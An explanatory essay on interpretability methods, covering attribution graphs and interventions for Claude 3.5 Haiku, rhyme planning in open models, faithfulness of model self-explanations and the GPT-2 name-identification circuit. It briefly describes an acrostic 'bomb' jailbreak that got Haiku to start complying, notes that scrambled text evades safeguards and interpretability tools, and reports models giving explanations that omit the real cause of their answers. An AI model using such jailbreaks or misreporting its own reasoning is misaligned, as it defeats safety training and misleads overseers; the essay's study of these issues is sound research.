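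Nikankin and colleagues had already found a similar mixture of approximate and last-digit rules by studying ordinary neurons, so this part of the account doesn't rest on transcoder features alone.

### Reversing the features

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed one group of features at a time, setting each feature to the negative of its original value. Reversing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the "near 92" features mostly intact, and Haiku output 98 with high confidence. Reversing the features for approximate size suppressed the size path without affecting the last-digit path.

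Ameisen and colleagues report answers of 98 and 91 and warn against reading much into the digits. The 8 in 98 could mean that, with the 6 gone, the model added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But by the same reasoning, reversing the "ends in 9" features should leave 6 + 6 and produce 92, and Haiku answered 91.

The graph implies only that Haiku will get the last digit wrong and keep the approximate size, and both answers fit that. The 9 + 9 explanation came after the result. A wrong last digit has only nine possible values, so such an explanation will sometimes match by chance.

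In a later experiment, Lindsey and colleagues used the fact that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active far from any explicit sum, for example in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which first appeared in 1960, so the volume was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the lookup feature for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This was a stricter test because the new feature's label implied that the year would end in 8, and because the text was quite unlike the prompts that had revealed what the feature does.

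### The Dallas tests

Lindsey and colleagues tested their Dallas graph in the same way. Suppressing the "Dallas" features reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital". Suppressing the "capital" features reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but barely affected "Texas". Without the "Dallas" features, Haiku named the capitals of other states, and without the "say a capital" features it continued with something that wasn't a capital.

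The researchers replaced the Texas features with California features to get "Sacramento". They took the California features from a second graph, for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". They repeated the swap with other places. Features for places that weren't US states sometimes needed stronger activation, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

Almost any serious disturbance could stop Haiku from outputting "Austin", but very few would make it output "Sacramento". The swap is therefore much better evidence than suppression that the content of the features matters. However, the swap doesn't measure how much the Texas step contributed to the original answer. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and an intervention strong enough to overpower the shortcut would produce "Sacramento" whether the shortcut normally accounted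 for a little of that answer or most of it.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use the Dallas test as the best available standard for checking an explanation. The researchers who ran it observed the result in Haiku itself, so a transcoder that misrepresented Haiku would tend to imply effects that did not appear. Šekrst and Geld add that the check is not fully independent, because the manipulated features belong to the transcoder.

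### What constrained patching guarantees

Cross-layer features are awkward to change because they write to many layers. Suppose a feature at layer 1 writes to the MLP outputs at layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the activity at layer 2 may help cause the activity at layer 3. If researchers add the feature's contribution at both layers while the model runs, they may count its effect twice.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, compute in advance what the MLP outputs there would be with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values. MLP outputs in later layers can still change in response. Attention patterns keep their original values throughout, so the test leaves out any effect the change would have had on where the model attends.

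This design guarantees some agreement with the graph. If an edge from a source feature to a target feature has a value of 2, reversing the source changes its contribution from 2 to −2, so the target's input falls by 4. The input must fall by the same amount in the original model if the target reads from the layer where the intervention ends, because both calculations use the same vectors and frozen attention. Ameisen and colleagues describe agreement for other direct edges as "nearly forced".

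An intervention tests a graph better through its effects further along the chain than through its effect on the next feature. If feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, then suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, but it may not reduce C or make the word less likely. Mechanisms missing from the graph could overwhelm the effect, or the path through B and C might not exist in the original model. On the addition prompt, reversing the "ends in 6" feature weakens the lookup feature, which is weak evidence if the two are directly linked. The change in the answer from 95 to 98 is much better evidence. Lindsey and colleagues also give most weight to changes in the model's output.

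### Choosing the strength and the layer

Setting a feature to zero often changes the output very little, so the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strength somewhat ad hoc. On their acronym prompt, reversing the feature for "the second letter is A" had only a minor effect on the answer, but making the reversal five times as strong had a clear effect. To make Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues activated synonym features at six times their usual level, though the answer switched at about four times.

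Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they have to push features beyond their normal activity because the features capture only part of each mechanism. They may well be right, but a strong push can also put a model into a state it never reaches in ordinary use. A feature that controls the answer at six times its normal activity may have contributed little at its normal level.

They also typically try several layers as the end point of an intervention and use the one with the largest effect. The published effect is then the best of several attempts, and a group of irrelevant features would also look more important after the same search. A fair control would search over layers for random features too. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), intervening on features and paths found with a cross-layer transcoder changed the output probability substantially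 more than random interventions did. That comparison measures the size of the change but doesn't test whether the output changed in the way a graph implied.

### Checks across many features

Researchers can pick case studies that happen to work, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran systematic checks. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the activity of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the graph's values for the influence of one feature on another was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. In a separate check, a feature's total influence on the output predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edges or its activation did.

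A correlation of 0.72 is high, but the check is easier to pass than it looks. It uses absolute values, so it would count a success even if the graph showed one feature exciting another when the first actually suppressed the second. Each ablation also covered a range of three layers, and constrained patching makes direct effects within that range agree with the graph.

A harder test is whether the replacement model responds to a change as the original does, which Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. They made the same changes in their 18-layer model and its local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised mean squared error about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the replacement's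 response at that layer could be about the right size but point in a somewhat wrong direction.

The errors compound over later layers. The direction of the response becomes gradually less accurate, while its size can become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size goes wrong because the local replacement model lacks the normalisation that rescales activations in the original. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better but do not respond to changes more faithfully. Shabalin and Piotrowski also hold that a change should have the same effect in both models, but they measure replacement with KL divergence and agreement on the top token, which they compute without making any change.

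Even perfect reconstruction would not show that a transcoder follows the same steps as the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small model that computes a logical formula in several steps. A cross-layer transcoder can match this model's behaviour while replacing those steps with a sum of one-step circuits.

Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level". For 36 + 59, the claim that last-digit features influence the answer is therefore better supported than the exact sequence of steps in the diagram. The measurements also come from the 18-layer model, whose transcoder reconstructs activations more accurately than Haiku's.

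### When the label is wrong

An intervention can succeed even if the researchers have misunderstood the feature. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some addition features, including a lookup feature for 6 + 9, which they took to be a feature for sums ending in 5 because of what followed it in text. Reversing either kind of feature should make "95" less likely, so the experiment on 36 + 59 can't show which label is correct. Researchers could distinguish the two labels with a sum such as 47 + 28, which ends in 5 but doesn't contain a 6 or a 9.

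The team also struggled to tell apart approximate features of different widths. Some features seemed to respond only to certain numbers, but it was hard to tell whether those numbers were just common in the text. The team suspects this problem is much worse for refusal features, which may have dozens of gradations. Harmful requests can't all be listed the way two-digit sums can. The team thinks labels such as "harmful request" and "unknown entity" probably lump together features that do different jobs at different depths. Suppressing such a group might well stop a refusal without showing which property of the request had triggered it.

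### What a passed test shows about a decision

When the answer changes as the graph implies, a researcher can conclude that these features influence this answer on this prompt, at the strength and layers tested and with attention held fixed. When a particular substitute produces a particular new answer, she can also conclude that the effect depends on which features are active, not just on the model being disturbed. These results don't yet show how much the features contributed at their normal strength, whether the model would have reached the same answer without them, or whether they play the same role on other prompts.

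The hardest thing to establish is what kind of state an intervention has changed. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment with natural language autoencoders, a newer Anthropic method that translates a model's activations into English and back. In a simple task where the model could exploit the scoring, the English text stated that even numbers were rewarded. Researchers edited the text to say that even numbers were penalised, turned both versions back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. Its outputs changed as expected, and the method's developers took this as evidence of an underlying belief. But the steering would have had the same effect if the state were a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

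In the Dallas example, the choice of word makes little difference, because "the model represents Texas" and "the model believes that Dallas is in Texas" lead to nearly the same expectations. The choice matters much more in a claim that a model refused a request because it believed the request was harmful. To test that claim, a researcher would need a case where that belief and the alternative explanations would lead to different outputs.

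### Haiku's account of its own sum

After Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues also asked it how it got the result. Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers made a new graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same approximate, last-digit and lookup features as before.

The answer of 98 is consistent with carrying, since someone who used the school method on 39 + 59 would also carry a 1 and write 98. The evidence against carrying is that Haiku has features for an estimate like "near 92", which the school method never forms. Those features mostly stayed active when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path. The graph leaves part of the computation unexplained, so it can't exclude a carrying step that the transcoder missed, but it does show that Haiku's account omits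 a path that affects the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its way of adding during training without any such examples to copy. People can also give sincere but mistaken accounts. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials the experimenters secretly switched the faces, and many participants then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The experimenters could detect the mismatch because they had a separate record of the original choice. An internal explanation of a language model could serve the same purpose, provided it is accurate.

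### A stricter test of self-explanations

A false account of the method might still draw on the state that produced the answer. Conversely, a model could give a true account by guessing from the question and answer alone. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, sets out what evidence would show that an explanation reuses the cause of an answer. A researcher must compare each favourable result with a control that keeps the procedure as similar as possible but removes the identity of the supposed cause. Only the excess over the control counts:

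specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

The experiments use multiple-choice questions with a known cause for the model's answer. Before each question, the model reads that an expert has chosen a particular option, which is always wrong. In three of the four models, this cue raised the rate of picking the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models rarely mentioned the expert when asked to explain their choice. Eftekharizadeh then compared explanations of the same answer after cues naming two different wrong options, and looked for the cue's influence in three ways.

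The first task was to find the model components that carry the cue's effect on the explanation. On one subset of questions, the top components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as random components of the same kind. On the held-out subset, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the required 2, and the effect was also too small relative to its spread.

Next, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the explanation's next-token probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run with the other cue moved them by 0.189, so the first shift doesn't show that the model reuses its reasons. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option the cue had named.

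The last method looked for directions in the activations that represent the option named by the cue. It treats an activation as a part that depends on the question plus a part that depends on the cued option, so subtracting two runs of the same question leaves only the difference between options. These directions predicted held-out differences very well, with R² values of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Eftekharizadeh then either erased the activation's component along the direction or replaced it with its value under the other cue, and measured

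Δ = ⟨p* − p, u⟩ / ⟨p′ − p, u⟩

Here p is the original set of next-token probabilities at the start of the explanation, p* is the set after the intervention, and p′ is the set when the prompt contains the other cue. The vector u is the change in log probabilities between the two cues, so Δ = 1 means the intervention had as large an effect as changing the cue.

Eftekharizadeh compared the real direction with two controls. One was a random direction that matched the overall geometry of the activations. The other came from the same fitting procedure, run with scrambled labels for the option each cue named. To pass, the real direction needed an effect distinguishable from zero, and the control had to reproduce reliably less than half of that effect. The control's effect also had to stay within 0.10 of zero. Eftekharizadeh fixed these rules before looking at the test data.

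| Model | Cue's effect on answers (percentage points) | Explanations that mention the cue | Result for the fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% | No detectable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% | Replacement effect of about 0.0001, fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% | Erasure effect of 0.0028, fails |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | Under 2% | Replacement effect of about 0.0005, passes |

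The Llama-3.2-3B results show why the choice of control matters. The real direction had a clearly larger effect than the random one, so a study using only the random control could have reported a positive finding. But the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the real direction's effect. The edits were similar in size, so a larger disturbance from the control doesn't explain this result. Scrambling also changed which pairs of options appeared in the fitting data, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the cue's identity.

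The pass for Llama-3.2-1B has a different weakness. Directions of equal length don't produce equal edits, because the size of an edit depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction. Eftekharizadeh found that the real direction's edit was about three times as large as the scrambled control's and about twelve times as large as the random control's. The real direction might have had more effect only because it changed the activation more. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass under the original rules and leaves a test with equal edits to another study.

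The largest effect in the table is only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, so the requirement that a control stay within 0.10 of zero was easy to meet and did little to separate the models. Switching the cue while the answer stays fixed also changes two things at once: which option the expert recommends and whether the expert agrees with the answer the model has to explain.

A failure under this standard means only that the researcher has not established a link. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cued option was easiest to decode, which was layer 2 or 3 in the models whose chosen layer the paper reports. Those layers are close to where the cue's words enter the network, and the explanation may draw on the cue somewhere else.

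## How behaviours are chosen for study: the rhyming poem and the prompts left out

The researchers who traced Haiku's answers about Dallas and 36 + 59 also chose those prompts, and they published cases where they had learned something from the graph. An explanation can pass every test on its own prompt without showing how often the model works that way. The best-known example is a rhyming couplet that Lindsey and colleagues used to study whether Haiku plans ahead.

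### The rabbit couplet

The prompt is a request for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". When Haiku outputs the most likely token at each step, it continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could improvise such a line, choosing a rhyme only at the last word, or plan it by first finding candidate last words and then writing towards one of them. The team expected to find improvisation.

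The graph for "rabbit" shows important influences from the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later promote the final word.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues changed features at the line break and let Haiku finish the line after "starving". Without any change, Haiku ended the line with "rabbit" 81% of the time and "habit" 19%. Suppressing the "rabbit" features raised "habit" to 95%. Replacing the "it" sound with an "ee" sound made "chimpanzee" the most likely ending, at 42%. The team also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" at each position in turn, which affected the ending only at the line break.

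Planning also requires the intended word to influence the words before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit" and dropped the comparison. They then let Haiku write the whole second line, 500 times per condition. When they suppressed both planned words and added "green", 73% of lines ended in "green", including "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green".

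For this poem, that is good evidence of planning. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", and the model often wrote lines that led up to it, though the researchers had to push the feature well above its normal strength. The famous couplet's ending was not the most common one, however. Only 22% of the unmodified samples ended in "rabbit", compared with 34% each for "habit" and "it".

### From one poem to a claim about Claude

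Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the successes they print ends in "a timid hare", so the count may include near misses. The experiment shows that an injected word can often control the ending, but not how often Haiku plans a word of its own.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports in a footnote that planned-word features were found in about half of the poems investigated. It gives two possible reasons for their absence in the other half. The transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan. The result is consistent with Haiku planning in about 50% of the poems, if the transcoder had a feature for every planned word, or in about 83% (0.5 / 0.6), if it had features for only 60% of them, for example.

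The public summary makes a broader claim than the paper. In the paper, Lindsey and colleagues make "only claims about specific examples". They say that planning is probably more widespread, but that they don't intend to claim this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published the same day for a general audience, says that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". It describes the tasks as representative of ten crucial model behaviours and leaves out the poems without planned-word features.

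The team had set out to show that Haiku didn't plan, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result. But surprising results are more likely than expected ones to become headline examples.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say that the published examples are success cases and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call the cases "a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". That rate is hard to interpret because "satisfying" has no fixed criterion and the team chose which prompts to try. The rate might well be lower on prompts that nobody had picked as promising.

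### Prompts the method can't explain

The method fails on particular kinds of computation rather than at random, and behaviours that depend on those computations tend to go unstudied. The published quarter is therefore not a fair sample of how Haiku works.

Attention is the largest gap, because the graphs take attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends, one sentence later, with "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has an edge running directly from the earlier "Sally" to the output. That edge is accurate but unhelpful, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word and not another. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph leads from the letter B in the list to the answer "B" without showing how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

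In other cases, error nodes hide the computation. Haiku refused a request for malware that was written with scrambled letters and capitalization. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. A transcoder is less likely to have learned features for unusual text, which people often use when trying to get around a model's safeguards.

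The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can help explain a behaviour. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar people or known answers suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to pick out the "can't answer" features from tens of millions of inactive ones and find out why they were off.

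One published case shows several of these gaps. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training, that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words. Haiku spelled out the word, started to comply, and refused only at the next sentence. The graph suggested that features for the start of a new sentence helped to trigger the refusal. When the researchers switched these features off and kept attention frozen, Haiku refused even more directly. When they let attention respond to the change, Haiku kept complying. The same intervention had opposite effects, so the main mechanism must work through attention, which the graph doesn't explain. The graph also couldn't show why Haiku didn't refuse as soon as it had written "BOMB", because the answer depends on features that stayed inactive.

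The method also has practical limits. Each graph explains one output token, the team had not scaled the method past prompts of about a hundred tokens, and tracing loses information at every step of a long chain of reasoning. The published cases therefore tend to use short prompts on familiar subjects where one word gives the answer. Many safety questions concern long conversations or a model's failure to refuse. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding no problem is only modest evidence that a model is safe.

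### Explaining where the model attends

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the attention gap. An attention head gives every earlier position a score for how strongly to draw on it. With x(q) as the residual stream at the position doing the attending (the query) and x(k) as the stream at the position it might attend to (the key), the score is

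score = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

where W is a matrix fixed by training. Sparse autoencoders describe each stream as a sum of active features plus a remainder. Feature i has a direction vᵢ, with activation aᵢ at the query and bᵢ at the key. Multiplying out gives

score = sum over pairs (i, j) of aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms involving the remainders

This splits the score into contributions, called query-key attributions, from pairs of features. Suppose a feature for expecting a name has activation 2 at the query, a feature for an aunt's name has activation 3 at the key, and vᵢᵀ W vⱼ is 0.5. The pair then adds 3 to the score.

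Researchers also need to know which heads carried a given edge in the graph. The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so Kamath and colleagues place a sparse autoencoder at every layer and trace one layer at a time. They then divide the attention part of each edge among the heads at that layer. However, without transcoders the links through MLP layers are no longer linear, and the resulting explanation may hold only for the prompt studied.

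On the Aunt Sally prompt, some heads first carry the information that "Sally" follows "Aunt" to the "Sally" position. The heads that copy the name then respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the copying heads' attention calculation, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the remaining attention patterns, altering fewer than half as many heads was enough.

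On the multiple-choice question, "correct answer" features at 1945 attract the model's attention, and moving these features to another option shifted the answer. This doesn't explain how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct. Inputs from the question appear to be involved, but error nodes hide how they reach these features.

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku answers yes or no when asked whether a banana is yellow. They unexpectedly found that one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another set when it clashes. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the attention calculation changed the answer from yes to no. They found no clear evidence that Haiku recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question. The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The original graphs would have hidden this mechanism because they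 added all heads together and froze their attention, so what researchers discover depends partly on the tool they use.

An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among positions, so a full explanation must also cover why the other positions received little of it. The scores for those positions are available, but researchers have to search them by hand.

### Existence proofs and missing denominators

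Lindsey and colleagues defend their case studies as existence proofs, meaning concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in some context. They argue that an interpretability method, like a microscope, should be judged by the discoveries it makes possible, and that a young field needs descriptive work to find the right concepts before it can study things more systematically.

This defence is sufficient for some claims. One sound example refutes the idea that a model trained to predict the next word can't plan, and failures on other prompts don't weaken that refutation. But the refutation then depends on that one example being sound, and choosing the best-looking of many attempts makes it more likely that the example passed a coarse test by luck. The microscope comparison is also limited, since biologists can examine someone else's specimen with a different instrument, but outside researchers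 can't do the same with Haiku, whose weights are private.

An existence proof also doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs, though readers may infer a frequency from it anyway. Suppose researchers make graphs for 100 poems. The graph is readable half the time when the model plans but only a tenth of the time when it improvises, because improvising depends on attention to the earlier rhyme word and the graph doesn't explain attention. The table uses these invented rates to show what would follow for two different models.

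| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Poems where the model plans | 50 | 20 |
| Readable graphs showing planning | 25 | 10 |
| Readable graphs showing improvisation | 5 | 8 |
| Unreadable graphs | 70 | 82 |
| Planning as a share of readable graphs | 83% | 56% |

Someone who sees only the readable graphs would think that Model B plans in most poems, when it plans in 20% of them. If the researchers publish just their three best examples of planning, the two models look identical. The examples show that each model sometimes plans, but not whether it does so in 50% of poems or 20%. Publishing all 100 outcomes would let a reader tell the models apart, though estimating the true rates would also require knowing how often the method misses each mechanism.

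### Planning in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, object that the Haiku result rests on a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 1,050 first lines from ten rhyme families. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they took the average difference in activations between lines with the two rhymes and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as it normally rhymed with the first. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters.

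A change in the second line's last word after the first line's rhyme sound is changed does not by itself show that the model planned the rhyme. The same change would occur in a model that wrote the second line without planning and used the first line's rhyme sound only when choosing the last word. To show planning, an experiment must also show that the intended word affects the words leading up to it.

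Maar and colleagues tested for this by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to complete the second line. Every model produced words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Topic might explain part of this result, because a first line ending in "night" tends to lead to a second line about darkness, where "light" is a natural last word whether or not the model planned it. Steering helps separate planning from topic because it changes the rhyme while the first line stays the same, and it did alter the intermediate words.

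Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set out two conditions for planning, and an experiment could show that either one is not met. Ameisen had also worked on the rabbit study. Forward planning requires an internal representation that causes the model to output a particular word or concept more than one token later. Backward planning requires that the same representation also cause the model to write a context suited to that word. Predicting future words from the activations isn't enough, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning.

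They applied the conditions to Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one simple task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article is "an" because "accountant" should follow. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

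Graphs for these prompts contained features for the planned word, even in some models that usually failed. Setting these features to zero reduced correct uses of "an", and multiplying the features by five increased correct uses. Boosting random features didn't help. Neither change to the planned-word features had much effect on "a", the more common article. The "accountant" features might have pointed in the same direction as the output "an", so Hanna and Ameisen repeated the test with all other features frozen. The effects became much weaker, which suggests that the planned word acts partly through later features that choose the article. This evidence meets both conditions, but only for planning one word ahead.

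The couplets gave a different result. The researchers collected 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. For each model, they traced up to 100 couplets that did rhyme. In the larger models, most of the second line showed little sign of planning. Near its end, features that signal an approaching line ending directed attention back to the first line and retrieved the rhyme sound.

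Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the forward condition held. For the backward condition, they tested whether the line written under steering made the new rhyme more likely than the original line did. The condition failed, because with steering on, the models produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line. The steering may have been incomplete, since their rules for finding rhyme features missed a fair number, but the result gives little support to the claim that the models plan across a whole line.

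In the larger models, features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before "in the night", appeared in only a small minority of couplets. Steering with these features in ordinary stories sometimes made a model build a suitable phrase around the word, and did so more often in larger models.

Models also differ in where they hold the rhyme information. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, and could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest model of each family. On random text, predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than guessing from word frequencies. When they copied in activations at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. This had almost no effect in every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, though copying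 activations at the last word of the line did have an effect.

The patching figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95% interval of 48 to 78%. But the contrast with the other models is large, and model size alone doesn't explain it. Ma and Rui traced most of the Gemma effect to five attention heads. When they passed on only the rhyme information those heads had read from the last word, the other rhyme appeared in 57% of samples, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activity at the line break.

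The follow-ups support the claim that some language models plan rhymes, but undercut the claim that models generally do. Gemma-3-27B represents the rhyme at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the rabbit poem, while most open models seem to get it by looking back to the earlier rhyming word. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with scale, so their weak result on couplets at 14 billion parameters is poor evidence about much larger models.

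### Ways of choosing prompts

Most case studies start with a convenient prompt, one that someone thought of and that gave a readable graph. This is reasonable for exploration, since each graph takes hours to read. A case study chosen this way can show that a mechanism exists but not that it is common.

Comparing contrasting prompts helps researchers find suppressed features. Ameisen and colleagues compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, and focused on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This revealed "can't answer" features that were suppressed for the Jordan question and would have been missing from a graph of that question alone. Activating the "known answer" features led Haiku to claim that Batkin plays chess. A pair mainly reveals what differs between its two prompts, so the choice of pair limits what researchers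 can find.

A family of prompts tests whether an explanation covers more than one case. Birardi and Paulo extended the Dallas prompt to all 50 states and tried to change the model's answer for each state to every other state's capital.

| Family of prompts | Swaps tried | Labelled groups succeed | Random features succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
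| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The researchers counted a swap as successful if any of several combinations and strengths worked, but they applied the same rule to the random features. The approach would have appeared to work about three times in four if they had tested only state capitals, and less than one time in five if they had tested only painters. The prompts in a family also share a template, and a circuit can change when the template changes.

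Random sampling keeps the researcher's taste from influencing which prompts are studied. Ameisen and colleagues scored their graphs on random passages from public text. These scores measure how complete the graphs are on average, but not how often a person could learn the mechanism from one. A sample of real conversations would better represent what users encounter, although many would be too long for the method. If researchers studied 100 random prompts and never saw a certain mechanism, they could be 95% confident that it occurs on fewer than about 3% of prompts, provided they would always recognise it. If they would recognise it only a quarter of the time, the limit rises to about 12%.

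Researchers can also start from an incident, such as the jailbreak or a case in which Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. They then have to explain that particular failure and can't switch to one with a tidier graph. Incidents matter for safety, as does the choice of transcripts to examine before a release, but they are unusual by nature, so studying them can't show how a model normally works. They also tend to involve strange prompts and missing refusals, which the graphs handle badly.

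With any of these designs, researchers can also write down the prompts and the criteria for success before making any graphs, then report every outcome. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before each intervention, but they ran the validation experiments only after identifying cases of interest. Hanna and Ameisen came closer to fixing their choices in advance. They used datasets and explicit rules for finding planning features, though they tuned the steering strengths by hand.

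If the researchers had fixed their list of prompts at the start, they might never have included the rabbit poem, whose result surprised them. But researchers can explore with one set of prompts and confirm their findings with another. After finding the rabbit features, a team could collect a few hundred new first lines, define what counts as a planned word at the line break, and publish how many poems had one, how many didn't, and how many graphs nobody could interpret.

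## A circuit re-examined for years: names in GPT-2 small

Unlike Haiku, GPT-2 small has public weights, and since 2022 several groups have re-tested one explanation of how it works. Wang and colleagues studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A person could solve it with a simple rule: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this rule.

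### Paired prompts and the logit difference

The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates, using random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

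Each sentence is paired with one that has the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name appears twice in this second sentence, so it has no single right answer. Comparing the model's activity on the two sentences isolates the activity that depends on the particular names and on the repetition.

### Activation patching and path patching

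In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the original sentence but replaces one head's output with the output that head produces on the partner sentence. If the logit difference falls, the head was carrying information that the partner lacks. The result includes the head's effects through later heads, so it can't distinguish heads that write the answer from heads that only supply information to them.

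Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver. They first save all activations for both sentences, and then:

1. They run the original sentence with the sender's output taken from the partner and every other attention head frozen at its original output. They record the input that the receiver would get.
2. They run the original sentence again, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond.
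3. They compare the new logit difference with the original one.

The team started at the output and worked backwards. With the logits as the receiver, patching three late heads lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching two others raised it. The team then looked for heads that affect where the first three attend, and found four. Further searches found the heads that feed those four. The result was seven classes of heads:

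| Class | Heads | Proposed role | Evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the name they attend to into the output | Direct test of copying |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | Direct test of copying, with the sign reversed |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | Attention shifts when patched; altered signals change the answer |
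| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal that a name has appeared before | Two attend to repeated tokens in random text |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same thing by another route | Two attend and copy as expected in random text |
| Previous token | 2 | Pass information about each token to the next position | Attend to the previous token in random text |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers fail | Four resemble name movers; the other four vary |

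### Evidence that a head matters and evidence for its role

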